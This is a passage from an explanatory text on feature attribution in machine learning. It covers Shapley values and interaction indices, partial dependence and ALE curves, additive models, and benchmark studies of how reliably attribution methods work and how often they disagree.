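For the loan, income gets 2 + 2/2 = 3 and living costs get −2 + 2/2 = −1. This equal split hides the functional form, because someone who sees only the 3 can't tell whether income added 3 by itself or added 2 and got 1 from an interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that a feature can even get zero while taking part in several interactions with different signs.

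Fumagalli and colleagues compare the Shapley value with two simpler measures, using the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, adding x₁ alone to the baseline raises the output by 1. Removing x₁ from the full input lowers the output by 3, because both products also become zero. The Shapley value of x₁ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. A large gap between the first two numbers suggests interactions, but a small gap may only mean that interactions cancel.

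They found such a gap in a language model that rated the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". "But" lowered the rating when it was the only word present, yet its Shapley value was positive. It had strongly positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable", as one would expect if the model treats "but" as a sign to discount the criticism.

### Additive models and their curves

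If a model has no joint parts to split, the Shapley value of each feature is its single-feature part. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that interventional Shapley values recover the curves of any additive model, no matter how much the curves bend or how strongly the features depend on each other. We can see a curve by plotting a feature's Shapley value against the feature's value for many inputs. When Bordt and von Luxburg did this for an additive model of survey data on commuting, using the default KernelSHAP program, the points lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

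They also proved a version of this result for interactions between features. Their n-Shapley values assign a number to every group of up to n features, and these numbers recover any model that is a sum of terms, each depending on at most n features. Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1.

The plots can also show that a model is additive. If every feature's attribution depends only on that feature's value, the model must be additive over the tested inputs, because the attributions add up to the output minus a constant. Vertical scatter in an interventional plot means the feature interacts with others. Bordt and von Luxburg saw such scatter in the attributions of age for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar known cases. The scatter shrank as they gave larger groups of features their own terms.

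Conditional Shapley values don't have this property. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ and the features are normally distributed with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The conditional attribution of x₁ is then 1.4x₁ − 0.4x₂. When x₁ is 1, the attribution is 1.0 if x₂ is 1 and 1.8 if x₂ is −1, so a plot of it against x₁ is scattered even though the model is a sum. The interventional version is therefore better for learning the shape of a function.

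### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Interaction indices give joint effects their own numbers. For features i and j, they start from the difference

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

which is the effect of adding both features to the set S minus their separate effects. The Shapley interaction index, from 1999, averages this difference over the sets S. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), it gave up completeness, which later indices such as Shapley-Taylor and n-Shapley values restored. Another index, Faith-Shap, chooses the scores whose sums best fit v in a weighted regression. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that this fit is exact if v contains no interactions larger than the chosen size. If it does contain larger ones, the indices distribute them differently.

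With a baseline of zero, pair scores at (1, 1) distinguish the average of x₁ and x₂ from x₁x₂, min(x₁, x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but don't distinguish the last three from each other. Scores at (2, 3) reveal more, because the interaction still accounts for the whole output of the product and the minimum, but for only 1 of the ReLU's 4 units.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) observes that a negative interaction score can mean either that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. For example, max(x₁, x₂) and x₁(1 − x₂) both have a pair score of −1 at (1, 1). Their single-feature parts are 1 and 1 for the maximum but 1 and 0 for the switch, so the pair score should be read together with those parts.

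The number of scores grows quickly with the size of the groups. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and over 75 million groups of five. Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate from data. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover checkerboard functions, which consist of a single joint part. They could estimate a three-feature checkerboard precisely, but with seven features they could only detect the interaction, even with a million samples for each value of v. Small samples also produced spurious interactions among fewer features.

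### Finding interactions among hundreds of features

Recent methods avoid listing every group by assuming that only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (2025) searches for these in language models with up to about 1,000 input features. In one test, people had marked the sentences (at most three) needed to answer each question, and SPEX found these groups of sentences more often than Faith-Shap did. But it needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five features among 100, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

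*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using a second regularity, which is that strong interactions usually come with strong interactions among their subsets. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, on average over 80% of the groups formed by dropping one feature from a strong group were also strong. Decision trees are good at learning this pattern, so ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, records the model's outputs, fits boosted trees to them and extracts the interactions from the trees. The results reproduced the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than attributions to single features. The method is probably less reliable for an interaction whose smaller subsets have no effect, since the trees then have no smaller effects to start from.

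*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits trees but calculates their interaction indices exactly and much faster. An optional correction step then estimates what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ, and it worked with over 1,000 features. The correction step helped mainly with fewer than 30 features. For larger groups of features, it often made the estimates worse, because its random error can grow with the number of features, and faster for larger groups. Many of the explained models were boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP's advantage also held for other kinds of model.

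All these methods explain one input by switching its features on and off. This works well for words, which are either present or hidden, but for a quantity such as income it leaves out every value between the baseline and the actual one.

### Curves of the output against a feature

We have to try many values of a quantity to see how the output depends on it. The table lists four ways to do this.

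| Curve | Procedure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual curve | Take one case, set the feature to each value on a grid and record the output | How would the output for this case change? |
| Partial dependence | Average the individual curves of all cases | How would the average output change if we set this feature in every record? |
| Conditional partial dependence | At each value, average the outputs of the cases that have roughly that value | What does the model predict for cases like these? |
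| Accumulated local effects (ALE) | Divide the feature's range into intervals, move the cases in each interval from its lower to its upper edge, average the changes, and add up the averages from left to right | How does the output respond to small changes in realistic cases? |

Partial dependence takes one model run per case for each grid value, while ALE takes two runs per case however many intervals there are. With 50 grid values, partial dependence takes 25 times as many runs as ALE.

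The curves can differ sharply when features are correlated. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, generated 200 points close to the line x₁ = x₂, with outcomes x₁ + x₂², and fitted a decision tree. Calculating partial dependence at x₁ = 0.2 requires combining that value with values of x₂ near 1, although the data contained no such points. The tree's outputs there were far too high, which made the curve too high. The conditional curves for x₁ and x₂ looked almost the same because each mixed the effects of both features. The ALE curves came close to the true straight line and parabola.

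Apley then fitted neural networks to 50 new datasets with noise. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many partial dependence curves were useless for recovering it. The partial dependence curves did describe the networks correctly, though, because the networks do give those outputs for the unrealistic inputs. ALE is therefore the better choice for learning about the data, but not necessarily for auditing a network.

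### A product with a flat curve

Even when features are independent, an averaged curve can hide a strong effect. One example is f = x₁ · x₂, where the features are independent and both average zero. The partial dependence of x₁ is the average of x₁ · X₂ over the data, which is x₁ times the average of X₂, or zero. The curve is flat, although x₁ affects the output whenever x₂ isn't zero.

The individual curves show what happened. Here are four cases with different values of x₂:

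| Case | Output at x₁ = −1 | at x₁ = 0 | at x₁ = 1 | at x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| x₂ = −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| x₂ = 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ = 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the function x₁x₂, each response curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope x₂, and the rising and falling lines cancel in the average. ALE averages the slopes, which also cancel, so it is flat too. The Shapley values vary because each feature gets x₁x₂/2. At (2, 2) both features get 2, which shows that x₁ matters but not that it acts through a product.

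If x₂ averaged 5 instead of zero, the partial dependence curve would be a straight line with a slope of 5. That line is more likely to mislead people than the flat curve because it looks like a simple linear effect.

It therefore helps to plot the individual curves along with their average. If they are parallel, x₁ doesn't interact with any other feature over the tested inputs. If they fan out or cross, colouring them by the value of another feature can show which feature is responsible. Here the slopes equal x₂, which suggests a product. A separability test can then check whether the function splits into two factors.

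Apley shows that if x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with variances of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the ALE curve of x₁ for the function x₁x₂ becomes ρ(x₁² − 1), while the partial dependence stays at zero. When ρ is positive, cases with a high x₁ tend to have a positive x₂, so raising x₁ raises the output. At low x₁, x₂ tends to be negative, so raising x₁ lowers the output. The curve is therefore U-shaped even though the function contains no square. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful and warns against reading single-feature curves alone when interactions are strong. A partial dependence plot for both features together does recover x₁x₂.

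### Models that consist of curves

One can train a model that consists of response curves instead of extracting curves from a finished network. A neural additive model has a small network for each feature and adds up the outputs. An explainable boosting machine builds each curve from many small decision trees and can add terms for selected pairs of features. In a model without pair terms, the curves are the whole model, and Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021) note in *Shapley Explanation Networks* that the curves also give the exact Shapley values without extra computation.

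Ferrere and colleagues trained both kinds of model, boosted trees and an ordinary neural network on six standard datasets with 8 to 81 features. These were the scores for predictive performance, where higher is better:

| Dataset | Boosted trees | Neural network | Explainable boosting machine | Neural additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | – |
| California housing | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
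| Census income | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 | – |
| Electrical grid | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Superconductivity | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | – |

The explainable boosting machine was never more than 0.04 behind the best model, while the neural additive model was 0.08 behind on the housing dataset and 0.10 behind on the electrical grid dataset. The researchers didn't tune the models for each dataset, so the smaller gaps mean little. On tabular datasets like these, I would try an explainable boosting machine before explaining a network, and use the network only if it is clearly better.

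The gaps were small partly because the networks were nearly additive. Single-feature terms, with pair terms added on three of the datasets, explained 88% to 99% of the variance in the networks' outputs. This check is useful when interpreting any network's curves. But a high percentage describes the dataset as a whole, and the unexplained part may still determine the output in an individual case.

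More interaction between features doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. Bordt and von Luxburg found much more interaction in nearest-neighbour classifiers than in additive models, yet the additive models tended to predict better.

An additive model can fail completely when the features matter only in combination. For the product of two independent features that average zero, the best additive model predicts zero everywhere. A pair term solves this, and so does a different kind of curve. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, use curves of weighted sums of features, which can express a product as a difference of two squares:

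x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Their network learned this from simulated data that included a product, and its error was close to the minimum possible given the noise. With enough curves, such a model can approximate any continuous function, but the curves may be hard to interpret. Here, a reader has to recognise that two parabolas together make a product.

Images are harder still, because we can learn almost nothing about what a picture shows from a single pixel's brightness. Wang and colleagues address this by building networks from small modules that each calculate Shapley values for a few inputs. If the network only adds up the modules' outputs, the attributions are its exact Shapley values. To handle images, they stacked the modules in layers. This still guaranteed completeness, but the attributions were no longer guaranteed to be Shapley values of the whole network.

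## Testing attribution methods where the right answer is known

If a heatmap marks the sky above an aeroplane, either the network relies on the sky or the method is wrong, and we can't tell which from the heatmap alone. Sixt and Landgraf call evaluating explanations circular for this reason. We want explanations because we don't understand the network, so we can't check them against our own understanding.

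Human judgement is a poor substitute for a known right answer. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) shows a message that a network assigned to an electronics newsgroup. LRP marked the surname "Kolstad" as evidence, but a human annotator did not. Since 11 of the name's 13 appearances in the collection were in electronics messages, the network had probably learned to use it, and LRP was probably correct to mark it.

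Researchers have therefore built tests in which they know at least part of the answer beforehand.

### Scrambling the network

Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers erases what it learned, so a heatmap that depends on what it learned should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this to Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 steps from output to input, and compared the heatmaps after each step with the originals. In a second test, they trained new networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, so their heatmaps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

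The gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the attributions. The outline of a bird remained visible after several randomization steps, and the absolute values still ranked the pixels in a similar order. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Each attribution is a pixel value times a slope, and randomizing the layers gives the slopes random signs. But brighter pixels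 still get attributions with larger absolute values, so the image remains visible. Basic LRP has the same weakness because it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that the test favours some methods for bad reasons. For example, it gives an advantage to methods with noisy maps, such as the gradient. The usual measure of similarity between two heatmaps depends on their covariance, and a map of pure random noise has a covariance near zero with any other map, so it would get an excellent score although it contains no information.

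Their other objection is that random upper layers still receive the output of trained lower layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layers can make the output depend on it, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. Their theorem implies that when the weights are random and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group contributes more than the strong group at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have connections that skip a layer, so randomising that layer may barely change the output.

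Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with one based on blurring. In each of 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest attributions and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is roughly the reverse of the ranking by randomisation. They acknowledge that blurring has problems of its own, so this comparison doesn't settle which ranking is right, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on the comparison. They accept that explanations should depend on the network's weights, and recommend using the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check.

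Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence, though, because random noise would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the check, and treats the low similarity of its maps after randomisation as a sign that they show what the model responds to. A failure is more informative, particularly when theory explains it, as it does for LRP's positive-only rule.

### Planting the answer in a text or a picture

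Another approach uses inputs in which only one part can justify the output. Poerner and colleagues shuffled sentences from different newsgroup messages, joined them ten at a time and had networks classify the result. If a network classifies the text as "electronics", the word with the highest attribution should come from an electronics message. In a second task, networks received the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb was singular or plural. The word with the highest attribution should be the verb's subject, which may be far from the verb.

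These success rates are for an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text word by word. The second column covers only correct predictions.

| Method | Top word comes from the right newsgroup | Top word is the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 25% | 63% |
| Gradient times input | 59% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 60% | 78% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 79% | 86% |
| LIMSSE | 83% | 67% |

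LIMSSE, their own adaptation of LIME, fits a linear model to the network's outputs for random snippets of one to six words. Short snippets are often enough to recognise a topic but may not be enough to link a verb to a distant subject. LRP did well on both tasks.

All the methods did much worse when the network made a mistake. LRP's top word was a noun of the predicted number, singular or plural, in 91% to 95% of cases when the prediction was correct, depending on the network, but in only 52% to 63% when it was wrong. Some of these mistakes may not have come from a misleading noun, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean the method failed. Still, people often want an explanation because the output is wrong, and this test gives them little reason to trust the methods in those cases.

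*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests attribution methods on computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", for which only one object, the target, matters. The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, 39,761 simple questions of this kind and 100,000 complex ones that may involve several objects. Its main score is the share of all relevance that falls on the target, so a uniform map scores 0.02 if the target covers 2% of the picture. If the target contains K pixels, the second score is the fraction of the K most relevant pixels that lie on it.

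This is a harder test than finding the main object in an ordinary photograph, where pointing at the centre often works. LRP's positive-only rule did well on it, but Sixt and Landgraf found that the rule's heatmaps stay the same for a wrong answer to the same question. If somebody retrained the final layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", these heatmaps wouldn't show the change. The benchmark can therefore show that a method finds the relevant object, but not that it explains why the network chose one answer over another.

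The scores may also be higher than a user could expect. Arras and colleagues tried several settings for each method and ten ways of merging the colour channels, then reported the combination that scored best on the benchmark. Someone with an ordinary photograph has no correct answer to choose settings by. The target is also defined as the object that a person would need to look at. A network that answers well probably uses that object too, but this is an assumption.

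### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Researchers can be more certain of what a network uses if they control its training. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained pairs of models in which a feature's relative importance was known, and found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets so that the correct attribution was known. They found deficiencies in heatmaps and in two methods that select or weight the words of a text, and recommended that new methods pass such a test before deployment.

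The evaluators in these studies know where to look, unlike a user searching for an unknown fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on a planted artefact and tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who didn't know about it. The three types of explanation they tested, including feature attribution, were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also wrongly flagged models that did not use the artefact.

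The copyright tag on the horse pictures was easier to identify than background blur, because people could recognise the tag as soon as the heatmap highlighted it. A heatmap that highlights the background because the network relies on its blur looks much like one that highlights it for any other reason.

### Removing what the heatmap marks

Planting a known answer requires special data. For ordinary photographs, researchers more often delete pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and plot how the output falls. A faster fall gives the attribution method a better score. Arras and colleagues note that one can compare this curve with the curves for a random order and for the most damaging order that a search can find.

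That second comparison shows a limit of the test, because the most damaging deletion order is itself an explanation, closely related to occlusion. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that many such scores are themselves attribution methods. A good deletion score shows that a method agrees with a particular way of deleting features, which is useful if that is what the user wants to know.

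Deletion also creates unfamiliar inputs. A photograph with hundreds of grey squares resembles nothing in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. The blurred patches that Binder and colleagues used make the pictures less strange, because they remove only the texture and preserve the colours. But the scores still vary somewhat with the kind of replacement.

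Another version, called remove and retrain, deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training picture and trains a new network on the result, so the network has already seen deleted areas when it is tested. Researchers then compare its accuracy with that of a network retrained after random deletions. However, the new network may use information that the original ignored. Suppose two features are identical and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution ranks the first feature highest. After that feature is removed, the new network uses the second and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible score.

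### A feature that only cancels noise

A suppressor variable raises a more basic problem, because people disagree about what the right answer is even when they know everything about the model and the data. Suppose a target y is +1 or −1 equally often. One sensor measures the target plus noise, and a second sensor measures only the noise:

x₁ = y + noise, x₂ = noise

The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the target y exactly. It needs x₂ to do so, even though x₂ is independent of y.

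The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. In one case, the target is 1 and the noise is 2, so the inputs are (3, 2) and the output is 1. The table shows what several measures assign to the two features, with a baseline of zero for measures that need one.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP, integrated gradients, interventional Shapley values | 3 | −2 |
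| Conditional Shapley values | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy lost if we remove the feature | 50 points | 31 points |
| Average output among cases with this value of the feature | 0.64 | 0 |
| Covariance between the feature and the output | 1 | 0 |

If the noise is −2 instead, the inputs are (−1, −2) and the output is still 1, but the attributions in the second row become −1 and 2. The uninformative feature now gets all the positive attribution, and the informative one seems to count against the correct answer.

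Conditional Shapley values don't remove the problem either. Knowing that x₁ is 3 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.64, and then learning x₂ raises it by another 0.36, to 1. Learning x₂ first doesn't change the expected output. The conditional Shapley value of x₂ is the average of 0.36 and 0, which is the 0.18 in the table.

A method scores well on deletion tests when it marks suppressors, because deleting a suppressor lowers the model's accuracy. With both features, the model is always right. Without x₂, the best rule is to use the sign of x₁, which is right 69% of the time. Retraining doesn't help, because the information x₂ gave about the noise is not available anywhere else.

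Wilming and colleagues worked out the general case, where the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. The best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −c · s₁/s₂ for every unit of weight on x₁, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the weight on the suppressor, x₂, is −2.4 times the weight on x₁, the only informative feature, so keeping just the top-ranked features would not remove the suppressor.

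Whenever the noise was correlated, the suppressor got a nonzero score from the gradient, LIME, both kinds of Shapley value, integrated gradients, partial dependence, deletion and permutation (shuffling a feature's values across cases). Counterfactuals also changed the suppressor's value. The measures that gave it a score of zero, such as those in the last two rows of the table, compare a feature with the output across the whole dataset.

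LRP can also give x₂ zero if its root point is the noise. In the example, that point is (2, 2), where the output is 0. Only x₁ differs between this point and the input, so x₁ gets the whole output of 1. But finding such a root point requires estimating the noise from the data, not from the network.

An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that SHAP, LRP, permutation importance and other methods failed to reject suppressors. It cautioned that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between fields, and it recommended simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

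### Dependence on a feature and information in a feature

Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to have a statistical association with the target, so they count these nonzero scores as errors. But the scores are right about the model, since raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. An engineer who trusted a score of zero and unplugged the second sensor would lose 31 points of accuracy. Poerner and colleagues similarly argue that, for language models, explanations should reflect what the model relies on, even if a person would rely on something else.

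Defenders of the attribution want to know what the output depends on, while critics want to know which features carry information about the target. The engineer needs the first answer, but a biologist looking for signs of a disease needs the second, and the −2 for x₂ misleads her. She can test the association directly by comparing x₂ in patients and healthy people, without explaining the network.

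The critics' criterion also misses interactions between features. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and the target is their product. Neither feature is associated with the target by itself, so neither could count as important, yet together they determine it. We therefore can't tell from a missing association whether a feature cancels noise or takes part in an interaction. Wilming and colleagues analyze only a linear problem and leave such interactions to future work.

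The critics' concern is still valid, because many users assume that a marked feature is informative. If a heatmap marks a watermark, they conclude that the network has learned a shortcut, even though it may be using those pixels only to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it. Trying to correct the network could then make it worse.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps can distinguish these cases. They cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that had already extended the results on suppressors to nonlinear problems. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three versions of the set. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and in the third, none did. They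 trained 25 networks on each version and tested every network on all three.

Each score below is the probability that a network correctly ranks a random picture of one animal against a random picture of the other, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
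| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, since they did much worse when it stopped being informative. The second row shows no such dependence.

Clark and colleagues then produced heatmaps for each test picture with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average for all pixels in the picture. This ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it in all three groups of networks. If heatmaps revealed shortcuts, the ratio should have been high for the first group and lower for the others.

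The next table covers the first two groups and shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained.

| Method | Watermark present in the picture | Watermark informative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 67% | 3% |

Deconvolution is a forerunner of guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values from gradients. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more relevance when it had been informative, but the difference was far too small to help someone looking at a single heatmap. An edge detector, which does not use a network, also gave the watermarked area a high ratio.

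The researchers considered four reasons the watermark might receive high relevance: it was informative, it was a suppressor, it was new to the network, or it was salient, meaning bright or sharply outlined. They concluded that salience matters most. Novelty probably contributed, because the watermark received the most relevance in networks trained without watermarks.

To separate the effect of brightness from that of sharp edges, the researchers reversed the colour code so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures looked the same, and the new networks performed about equally well. But LRP's epsilon rule and Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less relevance than the same area without a watermark, and so did integrated gradients in the first two groups. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermarked area more.

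The baseline probably explains much of this reversal. Gradient SHAP used a baseline of zero, and the epsilon rule is close to gradient times input, which also treats zero as absence. A bright watermark is far from zero under the usual code, where zero is black, but close to it under the reversed code, where zero is white. So part of what Clark and colleagues call salience is distance from a default baseline, which an analyst could change. They deliberately used the default settings because many users do.

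A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures. The researchers trained networks to tell 15,000 pictures of animals from 15,000 of vehicles. In one version of the training data, they darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version scored 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the class. Yet with every attribution method except deconvolution, the relevance of the lightness channel rose with the brightness of the test picture, whether or not the network had learned to use brightness.

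The reply that attributions are right about the model partly applies here too. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark did affect their outputs and some relevance was warranted. The study also used absolute values, which discard the signs, and the signs changed most clearly when Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised a network. The study therefore doesn't prove that the attributions misdescribe f. A more direct check would be to add the watermark and measure how much each network's output changes, and in which direction.

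The study undermines the inference that a bright patch in a heatmap reveals a learned shortcut, since networks with and without the shortcut produced nearly the same maps. It covered only standard convolutional networks and didn't control how much relevance the animals received. Clark and colleagues call for re-examining earlier successes, including the copyright tag on the horse pictures. The heatmap is now weaker evidence in that case, but the test with edited pictures is unaffected.

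Benchmarks with planted answers have a related weakness, because a method can find a planted object that stands out from its surroundings without reflecting anything the network learned. Clark and colleagues recommend planting features that blend into the background. Researchers can also run an edge detector through the same benchmark, which takes very little effort and shows how high a method can score using the picture alone.

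## Checking whether an attribution survives retraining or a change of method

Tests with planted answers evaluate a method in general, but an analyst usually has one network, one set of attributions and no known answer. The analyst can still change one part of the procedure, repeat the calculation and see whether the conclusion changes. Stability doesn't show that an attribution is right, since an edge detector's map is stable too. But a conclusion that changes with the random seed needs at least a qualification.

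### Three comparisons

| Change | What stays the same | What variation means | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the estimator with new random draws | Network, method, baseline | Sampling error | Use more samples, and ignore differences smaller than the remaining error |
| Use another method or baseline | Network | The methods answer different questions, or one of them approximates poorly | Decide which question matters, then compare methods under matching settings |
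| Retrain with another seed | Data, architecture, method | The data don't determine how a network uses these features | Limit the conclusion to the one network, or treat the features as a group |

It makes sense to check the estimator first, because sampling error also affects comparisons across retrained networks and across methods. KernelSHAP can give different results from run to run because the sampled feature sets and background cases can both vary. LRP and the plain gradient don't need this check, since they give the same result every time for a given network.

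Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured the effects of sampling error and retraining separately on breast tumour data with 30 features, or 435 pairs of features. They called a pair unstable if its two features swapped order of importance more than 10% of the time. When they ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one network, 11% of the pairs were unstable with 50 random background cases per run, and 4% with 200. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% were unstable, so a larger background sample would have removed only a small part of the instability.

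The 87% probably overstates the effect of retraining, because each new seed also changed the split between training and test cases. For boosted trees on the same data, fixing the test set reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) starts from interviews with 25 data scientists who explain models at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, they meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave them different signs. All but one of the 25 thought that the sizes of attributions from different methods were not comparable.

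Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method ranks a loan applicant's features as income (+), debt (−), age (+), and another ranks them as debt (−), income (+), age (−).

| Measure | What it calculates | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both methods list | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
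| Sign agreement | Share that both list with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both put in the same order | 2/3 |

The same two explanations can therefore score anything from 0 to 1, so a statement that two methods "agree" means little without the measure.

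The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. One of their networks used seven features to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial tool, would rate a defendant as likely to reoffend. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation between the two methods' attributions was negative for several defendants. On a network that classified news by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

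The results for images depended on the method and on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored whole segments of a picture, but only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Sampling error explains little of this. For the COMPAS network, KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 feature sets, and the researchers gave the other sampling methods enough samples that adding more barely changed the results.

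### Different questions and real conflicts

The pattern of agreement on the COMPAS data suggests that the methods disagree because they measure different things. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure slope, agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, which measure contribution. The slope measures disagreed strongly with the contribution measures, but neither ranking has to be wrong, since slope and contribution are different quantities.

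Sarpong and Commey generalise this point. They argue that we can learn about the model from a disagreement between methods only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and way of perturbing inputs. They suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing the value functions and baselines, and measuring each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. Analysts should report a substantive disagreement, they say, only if all of this matches.

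A disagreement that remains can help detect interactions between inputs. With the same single baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients are identical for any additive model. If they differ by more than the numerical error, the model contains an interaction, such as the one between income and living costs in the loan example.

People rarely resolve disagreements this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement and had to choose which explanation to rely on, they picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched intuition better (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

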